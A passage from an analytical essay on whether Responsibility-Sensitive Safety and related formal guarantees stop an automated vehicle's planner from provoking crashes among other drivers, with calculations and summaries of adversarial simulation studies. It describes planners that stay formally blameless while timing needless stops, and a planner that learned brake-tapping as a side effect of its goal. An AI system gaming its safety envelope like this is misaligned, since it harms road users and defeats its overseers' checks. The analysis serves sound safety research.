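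Junctions are worse for the other driver, because he may have priority. If the automated vehicle pulls out of a side road and a car on the main road has enough room to stop, that car must brake, and under RSS it alone is to blame if it does not. Mobileye concedes that people would often also blame the car that ignored the right of way. It answers that an automated vehicle will never be blameless under RSS but at fault in human judgement, because an automated vehicle on the main road will always brake. This answer does not cover an automated vehicle that pulls out of the side road, which is not at fault under RSS but which people might still blame.

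### Hesitation and blocked views

An ego vehicle can provoke a crash without moving suddenly. On a two-way road, if it drives unusually slowly, or speeds up and slows down for no visible reason, it may lead the driver behind to overtake when it isn't safe. That driver may then hit an oncoming car head-on, in a collision that doesn't include the ego vehicle.

Mobileye assigns responsibility for such a crash to one or both of the cars that collide, and none to the vehicle being overtaken. If the overtaking car moved into the oncoming lane when the oncoming car was already too close, the overtaking car is responsible. If both still had room to stop and neither did, both are responsible.

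Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who designed RSS, warn that an overly defensive car "inevitably would confuse other human drivers", and *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* turns this concern into a sixth rule, that a driver should not wait forever for a perfect gap. That rule is an aim for the model's design, and an envelope that checks distances and braking cannot enforce it. The definition of unreasonable speed contains a lower limit as well as an upper one, but it covers only vehicles hidden from each other, so a slow car in plain view does not breach it. Extra evasive effort would matter if an overtaking driver cut back in too close to the ego vehicle, forcing it to brake, but it creates no duty to slow down and let the driver in while he is still alongside at a safe sideways distance.

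The ego vehicle can also cause harm while stationary if it stops beside a crossing or near a junction and hides a pedestrian from passing drivers. The relevant rule, on limited visibility, binds the driver who cannot see and the pedestrian who is hidden, but not the vehicle blocking the view.

Mobileye's treatment of parked cars shows how little protection is left. A child running at 10 km/h from behind an obstacle may come into a car's view only when the car is less than 0.3 metres away. To rule out a crash, a driver would have to pass at under 1 m/s, even with five metres between him and the parked cars. Mobileye reasonably rejects this as too defensive. Its scheme considers only the driver and the child when assigning responsibility. The driver is not responsible if he was not going unreasonably fast, brakes without first speeding up, and is on average slower than the child from the moment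 the child appears. Otherwise he is at fault.

Neither of the two extra duties would require the ego vehicle to move out of the way, because it is in no danger of being hit and is not travelling at an unreasonable speed while hidden. Traffic law forbids stopping in many such places, and a manufacturer could add those prohibitions to the envelope, but they are not part of RSS.

### Braking that spreads down a line of cars

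In the worked example the gentler stop, at 4 m/s², harmed nobody. With more cars behind, it can.

Davis, Hourdos and Chatterjee, in *Car Following, Driver Distraction, and Capacity-Reducing Crashes on Congested Freeways*, draw on a model from 1972 that compares a driver's reaction time with his headway, the time gap to the car ahead. A driver who reacts faster than his headway can brake more gently than the car he follows. A driver who reacts more slowly has to brake harder, and he leaves less room for whoever is behind him. For cars that start at the same speed v, the stopping distances give

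1/A′ = 1/A + 2(h − r)/v

where A is the braking of the car ahead, A′ is the least braking that the follower needs, h is his headway and r is his reaction time.

In a line of cars travelling at 20 m/s, each driver follows 30 metres behind the car ahead, so h is 1.5 seconds. All the drivers have the 2-second reaction time that Intel calls common sense for humans. When the ego vehicle at the front brakes at 4 m/s², the first driver behind it needs to brake at 5 m/s² and the second at 6.7, and both stop in time. The third needs 10, more than the example's hardest braking, and the fourth would need 20, which no ordinary car can manage. The crash happens three or four cars behind the ego vehicle, which can drive away. If the drivers reacted in 1 second, each would need to brake less hard than the one ahead, and the disturbance would die out.

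A single slow reaction can be enough to cause this. Davis and colleagues describe a recorded case in which a driver looked down to adjust the radio just before the car ahead began to brake harder, at about 1.8 m/s². He took 2.5 seconds to respond and then had to brake at 3.3 m/s². He did not crash, but the drivers behind him had to respond to braking nearly twice as hard as that of the car ahead of him.

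Research on this effect dates back to at least 1970, when *Multiple Rear-end Collisions in Freeway Traffic, Their Causes and Their Avoidance* used aerial survey data to work out how a single vehicle could trigger several collisions. Such collisions can happen without hard braking at the front. The University of Minnesota's *What's really behind rear-end highway crashes?* describes 41 waves of stopping traffic on a Minneapolis freeway. The disturbance begins at a busy entrance ramp, and drivers further back fail to slow down enough. In a sample of 300 German motorway crashes with injuries, German Insurers Accident Research found that 32 per cent of the descriptions mentioned a traffic jam and 4 per cent mentioned emergency braking.

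Groza (2017), in *Traffic models with adversarial vehicle behaviour*, models hacked cars whose brake lights come on late. At 130 km/h, with 2-second gaps and 1.5-second reaction times, his formula gives a pile-up of about five cars. An extra 0.4 seconds of delay raises that to more than 25. The model in effect assumes that the first car stops instantly and every driver reacts equally slowly, so it overstates the pile-ups that ordinary braking would cause and is useful mainly for showing how sensitive they are to small delays.

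Under RSS, the rule about the car in front applies separately to each pair of adjacent cars in such a line. The driver who finally hits somebody is responsible, perhaps along with others in the pile-up. Neither of the two extra duties covers a crash between cars further back.

### What the guarantee takes out of the total

These cases fit into a simple sum. Let R be the expected number of crashes that involve the ego vehicle or that its conduct helps to bring about. Then

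R = E + O + N

where E counts the crashes for which the ego vehicle is formally responsible, alone or jointly, O those for which only other people are responsible, and N those for which nobody is. Every crash belongs to exactly one of these groups.

The guarantee sets E to zero, which matters a great deal because E would otherwise include the most direct ways of doing harm. Without an envelope, a misdirected planner could ram the car ahead or drive into a pedestrian on a crossing.

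O and N still depend on the planner, which controls when the vehicle brakes, where it merges, how steadily it drives and where it waits. N is probably small, because under RSS a crash between two road users who can see each other always has a responsible party. Most provoked collisions fall under O, including some where blame seems harsh. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) points out that slopes and road surfaces affect braking, and that conditions can change during a hard stop. A follower who cannot reach the minimum braking on a slippery patch has failed to respond properly, whatever he intended.

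The ego vehicle's influence on others can be measured directly. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) proposes looking at how one road user's action affects the range of actions still open to another. A hard stop in front of a close follower would score badly on such a measure, although it contributes nothing to E. The paper raises the opposite problem with RSS, which can hold a vehicle responsible for departing from the proper response even when the departure helped other people.

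### Choosing the moment

Bounding O by multiplying the number of sudden stops by the rate at which drivers fail to cope with them assumes that the stops come at moments unrelated to what the driver behind is doing.

Suppose that for one second in every thousand, the driver behind is so close or so distracted that a sudden stop is certain to cause a crash, and that he can avoid a crash the rest of the time. A planner that brakes at random causes an average of one crash per thousand stops, while a planner that waits for the dangerous second, about 17 minutes on average, causes a crash every time it stops. The driver behind is equally careful in both cases. Even if only one in ten of the moments the planner picks is actually dangerous, its stops are a hundred times as likely to cause a crash as random ones.

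An automated vehicle can easily recognise many of these moments because it continuously measures the gap behind it, though it can't easily judge the following driver's attention. In the Federal Highway Administration's data for 35 to 50 mph, 5 per cent of gaps were under 14 metres. At 20 m/s, a driver that close to a car braking at 8 m/s² has to react within 0.7 seconds to avoid a crash, even if he brakes just as hard. Groza gives 1.5 seconds as the general reaction time and says that experienced drivers commonly react in under 1. So for about a twentieth of the time spent following at these speeds, a full stop would very likely end in a crash, and the planner could identify those moments from the distance alone.

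A planner can provoke a crash even when crashing is not its goal. The planner that learned to tap its brakes to shake off close followers is penalized only when a vehicle follows too closely, so it brakes only then, when braking is most dangerous. This timing is a side effect of a goal that looked sensible.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues object to simulators because a new driving policy may do something the simulation never modelled. The same objection applies to human error rates recorded on real roads. Those rates describe how people cope with the vehicles they have encountered so far, so they don't set an upper bound on O for a planner that behaves differently.

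Average severity is a poor guide for the same reason. German Insurers Accident Research found that 16.9 per cent of injury crashes caused by following too closely led to serious injury, compared with 26.5 per cent of other injury crashes. But trucks were the main cause of more than half of the fatal crashes caused by following too closely. The harm from a needless stop depends heavily on what is behind the vehicle, which the envelope does not take into account.

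### Do other drivers' duties already limit the harm?

A defender of RSS can reply that the model does not rely on one car alone to prevent collisions. As Hasuo puts it, each agent may act on the assumption that all the others obey their constraints. The driver at 30 metres has a duty to drop back. If he did, the needless stop would be only an annoyance, and the same goes for the overtaker and for everyone in the line of cars. On this view, the rules that bind other people already limit O.

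The reply is correct about who could have prevented the crash, but it fails as a limit on harm. A duty reduces crashes only to the extent that people fulfil it, and about nine followers in ten were inside the example's safe distance. They mostly avoid crashing because the driver ahead seldom brakes hard without a reason that they can also see. A driver following at 30 metres relies on the front car behaving normally, and a misdirected planner can repeatedly make that car behave abnormally without breaking any rule.

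If people learned that a certain make of vehicle stops without warning, some drivers might adapt by hanging back, and O would fall. That would take time and probably some crashes, and it would do little for drivers further down the line, who cannot see which vehicle started the braking. Automatic braking could do more. If every ordinary car had the system proposed in *Vision Zero*, needless stops would cause far fewer crashes. With the parameters used here, though, the system would have to intervene for about nine in ten of the freeway followers in the American data, so either the parameters or drivers' habits would have to change a good deal first.

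One can also object on moral grounds that tailgaters take the risk upon themselves. This is partly true of the driver who chose the short gap, but not of his passengers, a child hidden behind a stopped vehicle, or a driver who kept his distance until somebody merged into the gap.

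## Whether other formal guarantees close the gap

Robotics researchers have been formally defining safe motion since before RSS existed. Their definitions differ in what they guarantee to people outside the vehicle. The strictest is absolute safety, under which the ego vehicle is never involved in an accident. Koschi (2021), in *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants and its Applications to Safe Motion Planning*, rejects it as impossible, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues did. Every workable definition therefore allows some collisions, and a misdirected planner could provoke these while still satisfying the definition.

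Two of the earlier cases make good tests. In the first, the ego vehicle needlessly brakes to a stop from 20 m/s at 8 m/s², and a follower 30 metres behind hits it. In the second, it stops more gently, at 4 m/s², which leads to a crash several cars further back.

### Standing still at the moment of impact

Passive safety requires the ego vehicle to be at rest when a collision occurs. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, write this as a condition that must always hold: if the robot's speed is not zero, its distance to every obstacle is greater than zero. They proved with the theorem prover KeYmaera that a robot can keep to it among obstacles that move in any direction, at any speed up to a known maximum V. A robot with speed v and braking b must stay further from every obstacle than

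v²/2b + Vv/b

plus an allowance for the time between its decisions. The first term is the robot's stopping distance, and the second is how far an obstacle can travel while the robot stops. Mitsch and colleagues say that this keeps the impact small, since at least the robot is not moving. That makes sense for a slow machine in a corridor, but on a road the follower brings the speed.

The needless stop satisfies passive safety because the ego vehicle comes to rest after 2.5 seconds, before the follower hits it. When it stops, the follower is 9.5 metres away and still travelling at 14 m/s. Mitsch and colleagues acknowledge that passive safety allows a robot to "go kamikaze and stop in unsafe places".

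Read strictly, the definition can even require the stop. With both vehicles at 20 m/s and braking of 8 m/s², the formula requires 75 metres to every obstacle, including those behind. A follower at 30 metres violates that condition, so the ego vehicle can only brake. Mitsch and colleagues describe a robot that has to stop for an obstacle close behind it, although it could simply drive away. Their remedy is passive orientation safety, which makes the robot responsible only for obstacles in its field of vision. If something from outside that field hits the robot, they consider it the obstacle's fault. This removes the unnecessary stop, but a follower who hits the vehicle from behind is still at fault, as under RSS.

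*Towards Provably Not-at-Fault Control of Autonomous Robots in Arbitrary Dynamic Environments* (Vaskov, Kousik and colleagues, 2019) builds a similar idea into a planner. A robot is at fault only if it touches an obstacle while moving. Before the robot sets out, the method computes its forward reachable set, which contains every place the robot could occupy while following any of a family of paths. Each path has a moving phase, a braking phase and a stopped phase. While the robot is moving, the planner discards paths whose reachable places overlap with where obstacles might be, and chooses the best of the rest. If it finds none in time, the robot stops as planned in its previous path.

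They prove that such a robot is never at fault, provided that the predictions contain the obstacles' true movements and the sensors' range is long enough. The proof holds for any cost function, the formula by which the planner ranks the permitted paths, so it also holds for one that rewards provoking people.

The treatment of stationary robots has an odd effect. Suppose the follower at 30 metres is looking at his phone and never brakes.

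- If the ego vehicle brakes at 4 m/s², he reaches it after 3.9 seconds, while it is still rolling at 4.5 m/s. The impact speed is about 15.5 m/s, and the ego vehicle is at fault.
- If it brakes at 8 m/s², it has already stopped when he arrives. The impact speed is the full 20 m/s, and the ego vehicle is not at fault.

A planner with an accurate prediction of this driver would have to reject the gentler stop and could accept the harsher one. (It could also keep driving, which harms nobody, but nothing in the definition makes it prefer that.)

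Vaskov and colleagues point out that a robot could satisfy their definition by standing still forever. They suggest a stricter definition that would require the robot to leave others enough space to brake or swerve safely. They did not adopt it because it needs assumptions about how other people react, such as their reaction time or rationality. They supported their proofs with thousands of simulations and demonstrations on a Segway and a small electric vehicle. A follow-up, *Not-at-Fault Driving in Traffic* (2019), tested a faster version of the method on simulated left turns across busy junctions, again without an at-fault collision.

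A contact-free crash breaks neither definition, since both look only at the distance between the robot and each obstacle.

### Leaving room for others to stop

The stricter idea already had a name in robotics, passive friendly safety. It goes back to Maček and colleagues, and Mitsch and colleagues gave it a machine-checked proof. The robot must not only stop before it hits anyone, but also stop where the others can still avoid hitting it. Once it is at rest, its distance to an obstacle must exceed

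V²/2b′ + τV

where τ is the longest reaction time assumed for the obstacle and b′ the least braking assumed for it. For a driver at 20 m/s who reacts in a second and brakes at 4 m/s², that is 70 metres.

Of the guarantees with a proof, only this guarantee plainly forbids the needless stop. Even allowing for the braking the follower has already done, he needs another 24.5 metres to stop when the ego vehicle comes to rest, and he has 9.5.

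This guarantee is hard to carry over to a road. The robot in the proof is free to brake at any moment, and it is friendly because it has kept far enough from everybody that any stop leaves them room. At 20 m/s, with the values used here, that means at least 145 metres to every vehicle, since the model allows obstacles to come straight at the robot. A version that accounted for lanes would need less. But on a road the following driver sets the gap behind a car, and the median gap in the American freeway data was about 30 metres. Mitsch and colleagues did prove that their safe robots can still reach a destination and pass an intersection, but they did not prove this for a queue of impatient drivers.

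Even a perfect version of the theorem for roads would have two further limits. It would guarantee only that the obstacle can stop in time, which does not prevent a collision if the driver is not looking. It would also cover only each obstacle's distance to the robot, not the distances between obstacles. In the line of cars with two-second reactions, the third follower starts 90 metres behind the ego vehicle and needs to brake at only 2 m/s² to stop short of it. He easily meets the theorem's condition but still crashes into the car directly ahead of him.

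### Safe against everything the law allows

Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, base their guarantee on traffic rules. A vehicle has legal safety if it avoids collisions under any legal behaviour of other road users. This is stronger than planning only for their most likely behaviour, and more practical than planning for everything physically possible, such as a pedestrian leaping into the road at any time.

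Their safety layer checks each new plan while the vehicle drives. It computes all the positions that other road users could legally reach, as areas that grow with time. It then checks that a short opening part of the plan stays clear of those areas, and searches for a fail-safe continuation that also stays clear of them and ends at a standstill in a designated safe area. If both steps succeed, the vehicle follows the new plan. Otherwise it continues with the last plan that passed, including that plan's fail-safe ending.

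The experiments come close to testing a misdirected planner. The team ran the layer beneath three planners, one of which ignored all other road users, in urban scenes recorded with a BMW. The vehicle stayed legally safe with all three. With the planner that ignored other road users, it approached a junction too fast, and the layer had to brake at up to 6 m/s². In another scene, where a pedestrian crossed unexpectedly, the vehicle kept alternating between the planner's path and the fail-safe one. Because the team applied the method to recordings, nobody behind the vehicle could react to its braking, so although the experiments could show that the ego vehicle hits no one, they could not have revealed a provoked collision.

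The needless stop passes this check too, at least while the follower obeys the law. The layer assumes that other people keep a safe distance when driving behind the ego vehicle, so its prediction excludes behaviour in which they run into it. If there is a crash anyway, Pek and colleagues write, one can argue verifiably that somebody else broke the rules and that the collision was not self-inflicted. They criticise RSS because other people may behave differently from what RSS assumes. But provoked collisions involve followers who drive too close or react too slowly, and legal safety leaves those followers out of its prediction.

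The layer's one real improvement is that when it detects a violation, it adds that behaviour to its prediction and tries to find a new fail-safe plan. A tailgater could then count as an obstacle that the ego vehicle must not stop in front of. How much this helps depends on what the new prediction allows the tailgater to do. If it allows anything physically possible, the tailgater may also accelerate into the ego vehicle, and no plan is safe. Pek, Koschi and Althoff mention a related difficulty in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, which is that such predicted areas can grow until they block the whole drivable road. A useful prediction lies somewhere between full compliance and anything physically possible, with a tailgater who follows too closely but does brake eventually. Choosing it again requires assumptions about how people react.

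The requirement that a fail-safe plan end in a safe area also goes beyond RSS. If the map marks the approach to a pedestrian crossing as a no-stopping area, no plan can end there, so the layer prevents some cases in which a parked vehicle hides a pedestrian. The check does not cover crashes between other vehicles.

Pek and colleagues drew on the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, under which drivers "shall avoid any behaviour likely to endanger or obstruct traffic". That duty would cover stopping needlessly in front of a tailgater, and probably causing a pile-up further back. They narrowed it considerably when they turned it into a condition a computer can check.

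Newer systems, such as *SanDRA* (2025), build on the same method. In *SanDRA*, a large language model proposes driving actions, and the system checks them in order until it can verify one as safe. It computes fail-safe manoeuvres in parallel. The following-distance rule it enforces concerns the vehicle ahead.

### A ban on needless braking

The most direct repair is to forbid hard braking without a reason. German law already does so for human drivers, and *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, by Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, shows how to make motorway rules precise enough for a machine. The paper writes the rules in temporal logic, a language for statements about what must hold always or eventually, and takes the details from German regulations, the Vienna Convention and court decisions. A rule for an envelope might allow braking harder than 3 m/s² only when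 a listed reason applies, such as an unsafe distance ahead, a red light or a person near the road.

This rule would prevent the plain case on an empty road, and it would have almost no effect on traffic flow, since by definition it forbids only braking that nobody needs. Listing the acceptable reasons to brake is harder. A ball rolling out between parked cars is a good reason, and so is an object that the sensors cannot identify. If the list is too short, the vehicle fails to slow down for a child, which is a worse mistake than braking unnecessarily. If it is long and vague, nearly any braking will qualify. General rules also produce complex formulas. Lercher, Reisenberg and Althoff, in *Efficiently Ensuring Traffic Rule Compliance of Motion Plans by Incorporating Scenario Knowledge*, describe planning under such formulas as computationally challenging and try to reduce the computation by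 dropping the parts that are irrelevant to the scene.

A misdirected planner could also make braking necessary by driving up to a slower car or a junction a little too fast, so that the safety layer has to brake. The oblivious planner in the experiments with recorded traffic did this even though it had no such goal. A ban on needless braking would not prevent this, because the braking is necessary by then. The ban also doesn't cover gentle braking that becomes harder as it passes down a line of cars, hesitant driving, or blocked views.

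### A duty towards the follower

Instead of asking why the vehicle brakes, a rule could ask whether the driver behind can cope. This is passive friendly safety turned into a limit on the brake. Let the ego vehicle travel at u and the follower at v, with a gap g, and assume that he reacts after r seconds and then brakes at b. He needs vr + v²/2b to stop, so the ego vehicle may brake at no more than

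u² / 2(vr + v²/2b − g)

unless something ahead requires more. (If he is very close and slow to react, the cars can touch before either has stopped, and the limit is a little lower.) With both cars at 20 m/s and follower braking of 4 m/s², the limits are:

| Gap | Limit if he reacts in 1 second | Limit if he reacts in 2 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 14 m | 3.6 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² |
| 20 m | 4.0 m/s² | 2.9 m/s² |
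| 30 m | 5.0 m/s² | 3.3 m/s² |
| 45 m | 8.0 m/s² | 4.4 m/s² |

These restrictions are not severe and would hardly affect traffic. Even with a car 14 metres behind, the ego vehicle could brake at a rate that most passengers would call firm.

RSS leaves this duty out because it can conflict with the duty to brake for something ahead. A fixed order of priority would resolve that conflict. The vehicles ahead would set the ego vehicle's minimum braking, those behind would set its maximum, and the minimum would take priority when the two conflict. The RSS proof about the car ahead would still hold, because the rule never blocks braking that the proof requires. The number of checks would also stay manageable, with one braking limit for each neighbouring vehicle. So far this argument is only theoretical. The theorem of Mitsch and colleagues concerns robots that keep their distance, and Vaskov and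 colleagues only suggest the idea for vehicles.

The limit protects a driver who reacts as quickly as assumed. Suppose both vehicles are travelling at 20 m/s, 30 metres apart, and the automated vehicle in front brakes at 5 m/s². A following driver who takes three seconds to react has only ten metres left to stop, and crashes. A planner that waits for signs of distraction could therefore still provoke collisions, though at lower speeds and with fewer drivers. The rule also does not restrict how often the vehicle brakes. Assuming slow reactions would be sensible, since the drawbacks are small.

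The rule does very little for cars further back. In the line of cars with two-second reactions and 30-metre gaps, it limits the ego vehicle's braking to 3.3 m/s², down from the 4 m/s² it used before. The first driver behind then needs to brake at 4 m/s², the second at 5, the third at 6.7 and the fourth at 10, so the pile-up has only moved back by one car. The ego vehicle would have to brake no harder than 1.6 m/s² to protect ten such followers if none of them can brake harder than 8 m/s². It would also need information about all ten, but its sensors may detect only the first.

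### Measuring what others can still do

A limit on braking covers only one manoeuvre. *Feasible Action Space Reduction*, by George, Zgonnikov and colleagues, proposes a more general measure. It compares the collision-free actions another road user still has after the ego vehicle acts with those the road user would have had if the ego vehicle had acted as expected. The share of actions lost is the ego vehicle's causal responsibility towards that road user.

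As a rough illustration, suppose the follower is 30 metres behind with a one-second reaction time, and his options are all the braking levels from 0 to 8 m/s². If the ego vehicle keeps driving, all of them are safe for now. If it brakes at 4 m/s², he must brake at 3.3 m/s² or more, which rules out 42 per cent of his options. If it brakes at 8 m/s², he must brake at 5.7 m/s² or more, which rules out 71 per cent.

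A filter could reject any action that removes more than a set share of other road users' options. In principle, this would cover both sharp merges and sudden stops without a separate rule for each. But ordinary driving constantly removes some of those options, so a strict threshold would bring back the over-cautious driving that RSS was designed to avoid. The result also depends on which behaviour is treated as expected. If a planner usually drives erratically and designers use its usual behaviour as the baseline, the filter would measure little loss of options from another sudden stop.

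The measure has been illustrated on simple simulated conflicts over space and comes with no theorem that a low score keeps injuries below some level. A version that looks one action ahead and holds everyone else's actions fixed would also fail to capture the pile-up, where the second driver's braking takes away the third driver's options. Nor does the measure account for distraction, since an inattentive driver has the same physical options as an alert one until he fails to use them.

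### Defining harm by its causes

The remaining approach drops responsibility altogether. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern define harm with causal models, which are sets of equations that state how some facts depend on others. Roughly, an action harms a person if two things are true:

1. The person ends up worse off than a default level, such as arriving home uninjured.
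2. The action, as opposed to some alternative, caused that outcome instead of a better one.

Unlike RSS, the definition counts the needless stop as harming the follower, because he is injured and would have been unhurt if the ego vehicle had driven on. His own carelessness is also a cause, but the stop remains one. The definition also applies to the driver three cars back, because the causal chain may run through any number of other people. It covers crashes without contact with the ego vehicle more naturally than any other definition here.

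Harm is difficult to use as a constraint on a planner. Stopping for a child can also harm a tailgater, so a ban on all harm would forbid some of the best things a driver can do. The safety envelope would need to weigh one person's harm against another's, which RSS was designed to avoid. It would also have to judge harm in advance, from probabilities. *Quantifying Harm*, by the same three researchers, addresses this and shows that the obvious method, adding up everyone's expected harm, can give unacceptable answers. Their work provides definitions and worked examples, but not a controller with a safety proof.

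Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, who also criticise RSS, wrote a program that checks whether a model of a system has a given obligation, and tried it on a published highway controller. An engineer could in principle use the program to test for a duty not to facilitate crashes between others. But the test would miss most provoked collisions, because their logic covers only outcomes that an action guarantees.

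A causal envelope based on probabilities would need to predict how other road users respond to the vehicle, including to manoeuvres they have never seen. Good predictions would leave a misdirected planner little room to provoke collisions. But if the predictions were too optimistic about some kinds of driver or manoeuvre, the envelope would allow the actions it misjudged, and a planner that gained from provoking people could learn which actions those were.

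## Simulation and driver experiments

The calculations so far show that a compliant vehicle could provoke a crash, but not that a planner would discover how to do so or that real drivers would respond as the formulas assume. Security researchers have used simulators to test whether an optimised car can find such manoeuvres. They are concerned more with malicious drivers than with misdirected planners, but the same method suits both. They reward one car when others crash, let it search, and count what it finds. In these studies the optimised car, called the attacker, takes the place of the ego vehicle. The surrounding cars are automated too, so the reactions of human drivers need separate experiments.

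### A lead car that makes its followers crash

In *D4+*, Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues (2025) simulated four cars in a line on a straight highway, using the driving simulator CARLA. The attacker drove the first car, and the three behind it ran on adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed on a clear road and a set gap behind a slower car. The team assumed that heavy traffic prevented lane changes.

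The attacker's objective was to make two of the cars following it crash without making contact itself. Two followers counted as having crashed if they ever came closer together than a fixed safety distance. The attacker had to keep more than that distance from the car directly behind it at all times.

Each simulated run received a score for how nearly it met both conditions, and a search program used the scores to choose what to try next. In one set of runs, the attacker could only adjust fixed patterns of braking and acceleration, at 20 m/s and with following gaps of 2 to 9 metres. That produced 778 crashes. In another set it controlled throttle and brake freely, with gaps of 3 to 15 metres and target speeds of 20, 25 and 30 m/s. That produced 4,672:

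| Search method and starting condition | 20 m/s | 25 m/s | 30 m/s | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian optimisation, cars start from rest | 467 | 473 | 654 | 1,594 |
| Cross-entropy, cars start from rest | 122 | 77 | 170 | 369 |
| Bayesian optimisation, cars already at speed | 664 | 619 | 557 | 1,840 |
| Cross-entropy, cars already at speed | 244 | 281 | 344 | 869 |

These totals depend heavily on the search method and are not crash rates, because a search keeps trying variations of any pattern that causes a crash. With the same followers, Bayesian optimisation, which concentrates on whatever has worked so far, found more than four times as many crashes from rest as the cross-entropy method, which samples more widely. The counts do show that such patterns exist at all three speeds and that a modest search, with only 100 simulations for each combination of conditions, can find them.

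Most crashes happened at gaps of 5 to 7 metres with the fixed patterns and 7 to 9 metres with free control. Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues write in one passage that the cruise control avoids any collision at gaps of 14 metres or more, whatever the attacker does, but in their conclusions they write that the attacker succeeded least at gaps of at least 11 metres. Higher speeds helped the attacker succeed at longer gaps.

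Many of the crashes would have been minor. With the fixed patterns, the colliding cars differed in speed by 6 to 9 km/h on average and by 25 km/h in the worst case.

At the shortest gaps the attacker usually failed, because the car behind ran into it. With one pattern and Bayesian search, the car behind hit the attacker in all 100 attempts at each of 2, 3 and 4 metres, but in 9 of 100 at 5 metres. The study counts these runs as failures, although they are also provoked collisions. A planner that gave no weight to damage to its own vehicle might not avoid them, so the published totals leave out some of the harm it could do.

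### Whether that lead car would pass an RSS check

The followers in D4+ were much too close by RSS standards. With the example values that Hasuo quotes, including a response time of 0.3 seconds, the safe distance is 34 metres at 20 m/s and 70 metres at 30 m/s. The simulated cars kept a distance of at most 15 metres, so they were violating RSS before the attacker did anything, and under RSS they would be responsible for hitting each other.

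The setup is somewhat artificial because a gap of 8 metres at 20 m/s is only 0.4 seconds, much closer than most drivers in the American freeway data followed. Cruise control that keeps the same distance at every speed is also a weak design, and the paper suggests controllers that adjust the gap to the speed.

However, the followers didn't need the full RSS distance to be safe, because that distance allows for a rear car that brakes much less hard than the front car. If both can brake at 8 m/s², the formula gives about 8 metres at 20 m/s and 11 metres at 30 m/s. These distances are fairly close to the gaps at which crashes in D4+ became less frequent, as expected if the simulated cars had similar brakes. An automated follower that reacts quickly and brakes well may be hard to provoke into a collision even when it follows much closer than the RSS distance.

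It is less clear whether the attacker obeyed RSS. It could use the full range of its brakes, and the study did not compare its deceleration with B, the hardest braking that RSS allows a front car. Almost no other basic limit would have applied, because the attacker had nobody ahead of it and stayed in its lane. If B is the hardest emergency stop a car can make, as Hasuo describes it, the attacker may have complied throughout. But if regulators set B at 8 m/s², a full stop in a car with good brakes could break the rule. The duty of extra evasive effort, read literally, would also count against the attacker.

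Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues expect the attack to be less reliable against human drivers. A particular cruise controller reacts predictably, so an attacker who finds a weakness can exploit it in every car with the same software. Human drivers vary more, and the paper suggests that a human follower would hit the attacker "more often than not". That would defeat an attacker who wants to escape unharmed, but it would not make the road safer, because a crash into the attacker can also hurt people.

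### Attackers that obey the traffic rules

*Discovering Adversarial Driving Maneuvers against Autonomous Vehicles* (Song, Ozmen and colleagues, 2023) describes Acero, a program that searches for manoeuvres that look innocent to an onlooker but cause an automated car to break a safety rule. The researchers tested it in the CARLA simulator against two open-source systems: openpilot, which assists a human driver, and Autoware, which is designed to drive without one in defined areas.

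The attacker had to stay out of trouble as well as out of danger. Song and colleagues gave it seven constraints:

1. Obey traffic signals and signs, including speed limits.
2. Stay on the correct side of the road.
3. Never brake and accelerate at the same time.
4. Never use more than 60 per cent of the available throttle, brake or steering.
5. Never collide with anyone.
6. Keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead.
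7. Keep a safe distance when changing lanes.

Acero tests each command in the simulator before choosing it. If the attacker breaks a constraint, the program rewinds the scene and tries another. This makes it the closest in these studies to an adversarial planner working above a safety envelope, though its rules differ from those of RSS. The fourth constraint, which Song and colleagues included to prevent brake-checking, is stricter than the RSS limit on a front car. The distance constraints are weaker in one respect, because they use time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed). A car that tailgates at exactly the speed of the car ahead therefore never violates them.

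Across 7,000 tests, Acero found 341 cases in which the victim broke a safety rule, 219 with openpilot and 122 with Autoware. In 73.3 per cent of these, the victim hit something other than the attacker: another vehicle in 57.8 per cent, a pedestrian or cyclist in 8.5 per cent, and a fixed object in 7 per cent. In the rest, it left its lane without hitting anything. The most productive scenario was a highway where openpilot was supposed to follow another car safely. With other traffic present, this scenario led to 78 collisions in 500 tests.

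An attacker that keeps to traffic law, avoids harsh braking and touches nobody can still lead automated vehicles to crash. But the results depended heavily on flaws in the victims' software. Song and colleagues sorted the manoeuvres into 28 groups and traced 13 to a blocked view, 10 to perception errors and 5 to planning errors. In one case, the attacker feinted towards the victim's lane near a stopped police car. Autoware's tracking then confused the attacker with the police car and predicted that the police car was about to turn, so the victim drove into it. A human driver would be unlikely to make that mistake. One of the planning failures disappeared when the team changed one setting in Autoware. The software versions they tested are also now several years old.

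Blocked views are more relevant to human drivers, who can't see through the vehicle ahead either. Song and colleagues still expect people to do better. In one example, openpilot drove into a wall because the attacker had briefly hidden a bend in the road. They point out that a human driver would have seen the bend beforehand and slowed down once the view was blocked.

Acero also gives a rough measure of how much more often an attacker causes violations when it has a goal. Without guidance, an attacker issuing arbitrary commands within the same constraints caused violations about 3.5 times less often. This difference is far smaller than the hundredfold one in the earlier example of a planner that waits for a dangerous moment, but the two aren't directly comparable. The unguided attacker was already close to the victim in a scene built for the test, and an ordinary vehicle would rarely be in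 that position.

Song and colleagues replayed one manoeuvre from each group with random errors of up to 5 per cent in the controls, and only about a quarter of the attempts succeeded. Changing the weather also made most attempts fail. This sensitivity is a bigger problem for a criminal who wants to copy a recorded manoeuvre by hand than for a planner that can keep adjusting to what the victim does.

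### An attacker rewarded for the victim's fault

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Socially Acceptable Perturbations for Efficient Evaluation of Autonomous Vehicles*, trained an attacking car on a simulated three-lane highway. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn reward. The attacker gained reward when the victim crashed and was at fault under rules based on RSS, and lost reward when another car was at fault. It gained most when the victim made no last-moment effort to avoid the crash. The aim was to find weaknesses in automated vehicles without an attacker that simply drove recklessly.

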